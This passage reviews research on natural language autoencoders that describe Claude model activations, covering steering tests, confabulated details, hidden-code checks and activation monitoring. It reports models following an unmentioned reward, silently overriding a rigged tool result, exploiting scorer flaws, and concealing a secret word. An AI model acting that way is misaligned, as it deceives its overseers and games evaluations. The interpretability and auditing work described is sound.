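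The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. In one test, another model classified texts using only the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 86% over this stage.

### Changing the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse"

In the first causal test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The team then changed the plan in four steps:

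1. They edited the description throughout, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor.
3. They subtracted the first reconstruction from the second to get a direction, Δ.
4. They added this direction to the model's activation at the line break, in one layer, and left the visible text unchanged.

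The formula for the last step is

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original activation. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ makes the added vector's length the same for small and large edits. The subtraction in step 3 cancels whatever the two reconstructions have in common, including shared errors.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The team counts the steering as successful only about half the time, because many completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

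Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. Part of the difficulty with Opus 4.6 may therefore be that its plan matters most at a different layer.

The experimenters chose the edit, so a common cause can't explain why the rhyme changed. But the edited description contained the words "mouse" and "house", and the direction might have made those words more likely without changing a plan.

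### Changing which answers the model expects to be rewarded

The second test avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number when the formula was absent, but almost always gave an even one when it was present, and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions showed the reward most clearly at the formula's closing bracket.

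Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of that position, averaged the resulting directions, and added the average at that position only. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random direction. It still answered with a number every time. They take this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the situation, which comes before its choice of number.

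Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading: the direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if it had been told in its prompt that even numbers are penalized. The state the team changed could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and all three would respond to the steering in the same way.

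The effect is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, and the team reports that the experiment does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

Neither test shows that the original description had to be accurate for the steering to work. The reconstructor is a language model, and it may be able to turn any sentence about penalties into a direction that steers the model accordingly. An experimenter could check this by making the same edit to a description of an unrelated text, which would be a stronger comparison than a random direction. If the resulting direction worked equally well, the steering would show that the reconstructor can produce directions that change the model's behavior, but not that the verbalizer describes the model's internal state accurately.

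### A description outside the model's computation

In normal operation, the target model neither writes nor reads the description:

```
Normal run:   activation ───► later text
                  └───► description

Edited run:   edited description ───► direction ───► activation ───► later text
```

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, contrasts natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions with a chain of thought, which can influence what the model does. An NLA description has no such influence unless an experimenter feeds it back. The steering results are therefore not evidence that a model's own plans or summaries control its later reasoning.

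The method lets researchers change a model's internal state by editing a readable description of it, while the visible text stays the same. This could help separate the effect of a written summary from that of an internal state that causes both the summary and the later reasoning. In the pencil trace, the words "which I have checked" may have accompanied an internal record that the first product was settled. A researcher could delete those words in some runs. In others, she could keep them but mark the product as unchecked in the description of the activation there. If the model went back to line 1 only after the second edit, the internal record, rather than the words, would have kept it from going back. If the model didn't go back after the second edit, the result would be harder to interpret, because the edit changes only one layer at one position and the record may be spread over several.

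In one of the team's case studies, a calculation that Opus 4.6 hadn't written down affected its later answer. The model had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the team had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then returned to that result. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph showed that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the one it had calculated.

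### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that a description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. They therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion by other means.

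The formula for L doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the training on summaries, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that first names the apologetic words that trigger a state, then explains the state as the model's choice to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, in which case the second part could be false without lowering the score.

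Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that readers will learn the truth from the descriptions. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "mouse" for "rabbit" and "rabbit" for "mouse", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstruction score (FVE) would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead readers. An experiment by Zhang and Turner (2026), which Denamganaï cites, comes close to this in practice. They started an NLA on implausible claims, and it reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard one, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

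*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. It compares each claim in a description with the text the target model read. It also tests how often another model can use the description to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Target model | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | True continuation picked |
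|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names. Such a description may still help a reader predict that a name comes next. The percentages of bad claims don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's internal state, because a true statement about a rhyme the model is planning would also lack support in the text so far.

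Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose as reconstruction improved. They also identify a kind of true information that the reward ignores. When activations have length 1, the lowest possible average loss for a description z is

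2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description correctly says that it is horizontal. Left and right average to zero, so the loss is 2, the same as with no description at all.

An alternative called Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the written description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy falls between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" in the description now helps the reconstructor settle on "right". Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but didn't eliminate them.

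### What paraphrasing and shuffling can establish

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code that hides information in the choice or order of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, as expected, because it removes information.

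The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning. Like the paraphrase test for summaries, this control can show whether an effect depends on content or wording, but not whether the content is true, because a false claim about a white jacket stays false when translated into French. The team applied the control only to reconstruction. To test whether meaning also produces the steering effect, they could paraphrase the original and edited descriptions before subtracting, then check whether the new direction still changes the rhyme.

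Another kind of shuffling gives a reader the description of a different activation, which shows how much the reader could have guessed without the right one. Denamganaï used this control in a test with 96 conversations. A language model read an NLA description from Qwen2.5-7B and had to pick the true account of the conversation from a list in which the others had one or two altered claims. The score is the share of false accounts ranked below the true one, with ties counting half, and the gain is

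gain = (score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score)

The reader scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with one from another conversation, a gain of about 12% of the possible improvement. With the transcript itself, the gain was 99.7%. Gemma-3-12B's descriptions gave a gain of 26%. The reader did much better when the false accounts came from different conversations, scoring 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions. The descriptions evidently convey a conversation's topic but few of the details that distinguish a true account from a false one.

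The comparison with the transcript is somewhat unfair, because Denamganaï selected the false accounts using a model that had read the transcript. A general-purpose probe on the activations also did poorly at separating true accounts from altered ones, so some details may be hard to recover from a single activation by any method.

### Claims about causes

The descriptions would be most useful for learning what an internal state is or does, which transcripts can't settle. Some evidence suggests that the descriptions depend on such states. They mentioned testing more often when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards the idea that it was being tested, and less often when they steered it away. This held even on benchmarks where the model wrote nothing about being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that the state might represent only how artificial the prompt looks, a representation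 that would change in the same way.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word, so they had a known answer to check against. They subtracted the original model's activations from each trained model's activations and had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe the difference. The secret word appeared in the NLA's descriptions for most of these models.

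Denamganaï's test of whether NLA descriptions reveal what caused an answer had a less favourable result. Some prompts contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, and running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, so a reader looking for the reason behind an answer would have missed it.

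A description can also miss the cause of a model's behavior, depending on which layer the NLA reads. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI auditor had to discover why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA found this motive in 12% to 15% of runs, while auditors with other tools found it in less than 3%. That NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. Descriptions from NLAs for a later layer mentioned some of the odd habits but not the motive. A model may therefore have a plan or doubt that its description doesn't mention.

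Šekrst and Geld propose turning the couplet experiment into a routine check. A researcher would edit only the clause describing what a state does, then compare the two reconstructions. If they barely differ, the reconstruction score is no evidence for that clause. If they do differ, the researcher steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behaviour matches the clause. Even a successful check would need the comparison with an unrelated description, since the edit might produce the behaviour by itself.

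### Anthropic's position in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year the team has turned to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing it down, which makes it riskier to monitor only their text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning.

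Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates unwanted behaviour, such as cyberattacks on real people and systems, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. NLAs could help with both kinds of work, but in their original form they generated hundreds of tokens for every activation they described, so in May 2026 Anthropic considered it impractical to run them on every token of a long transcript.
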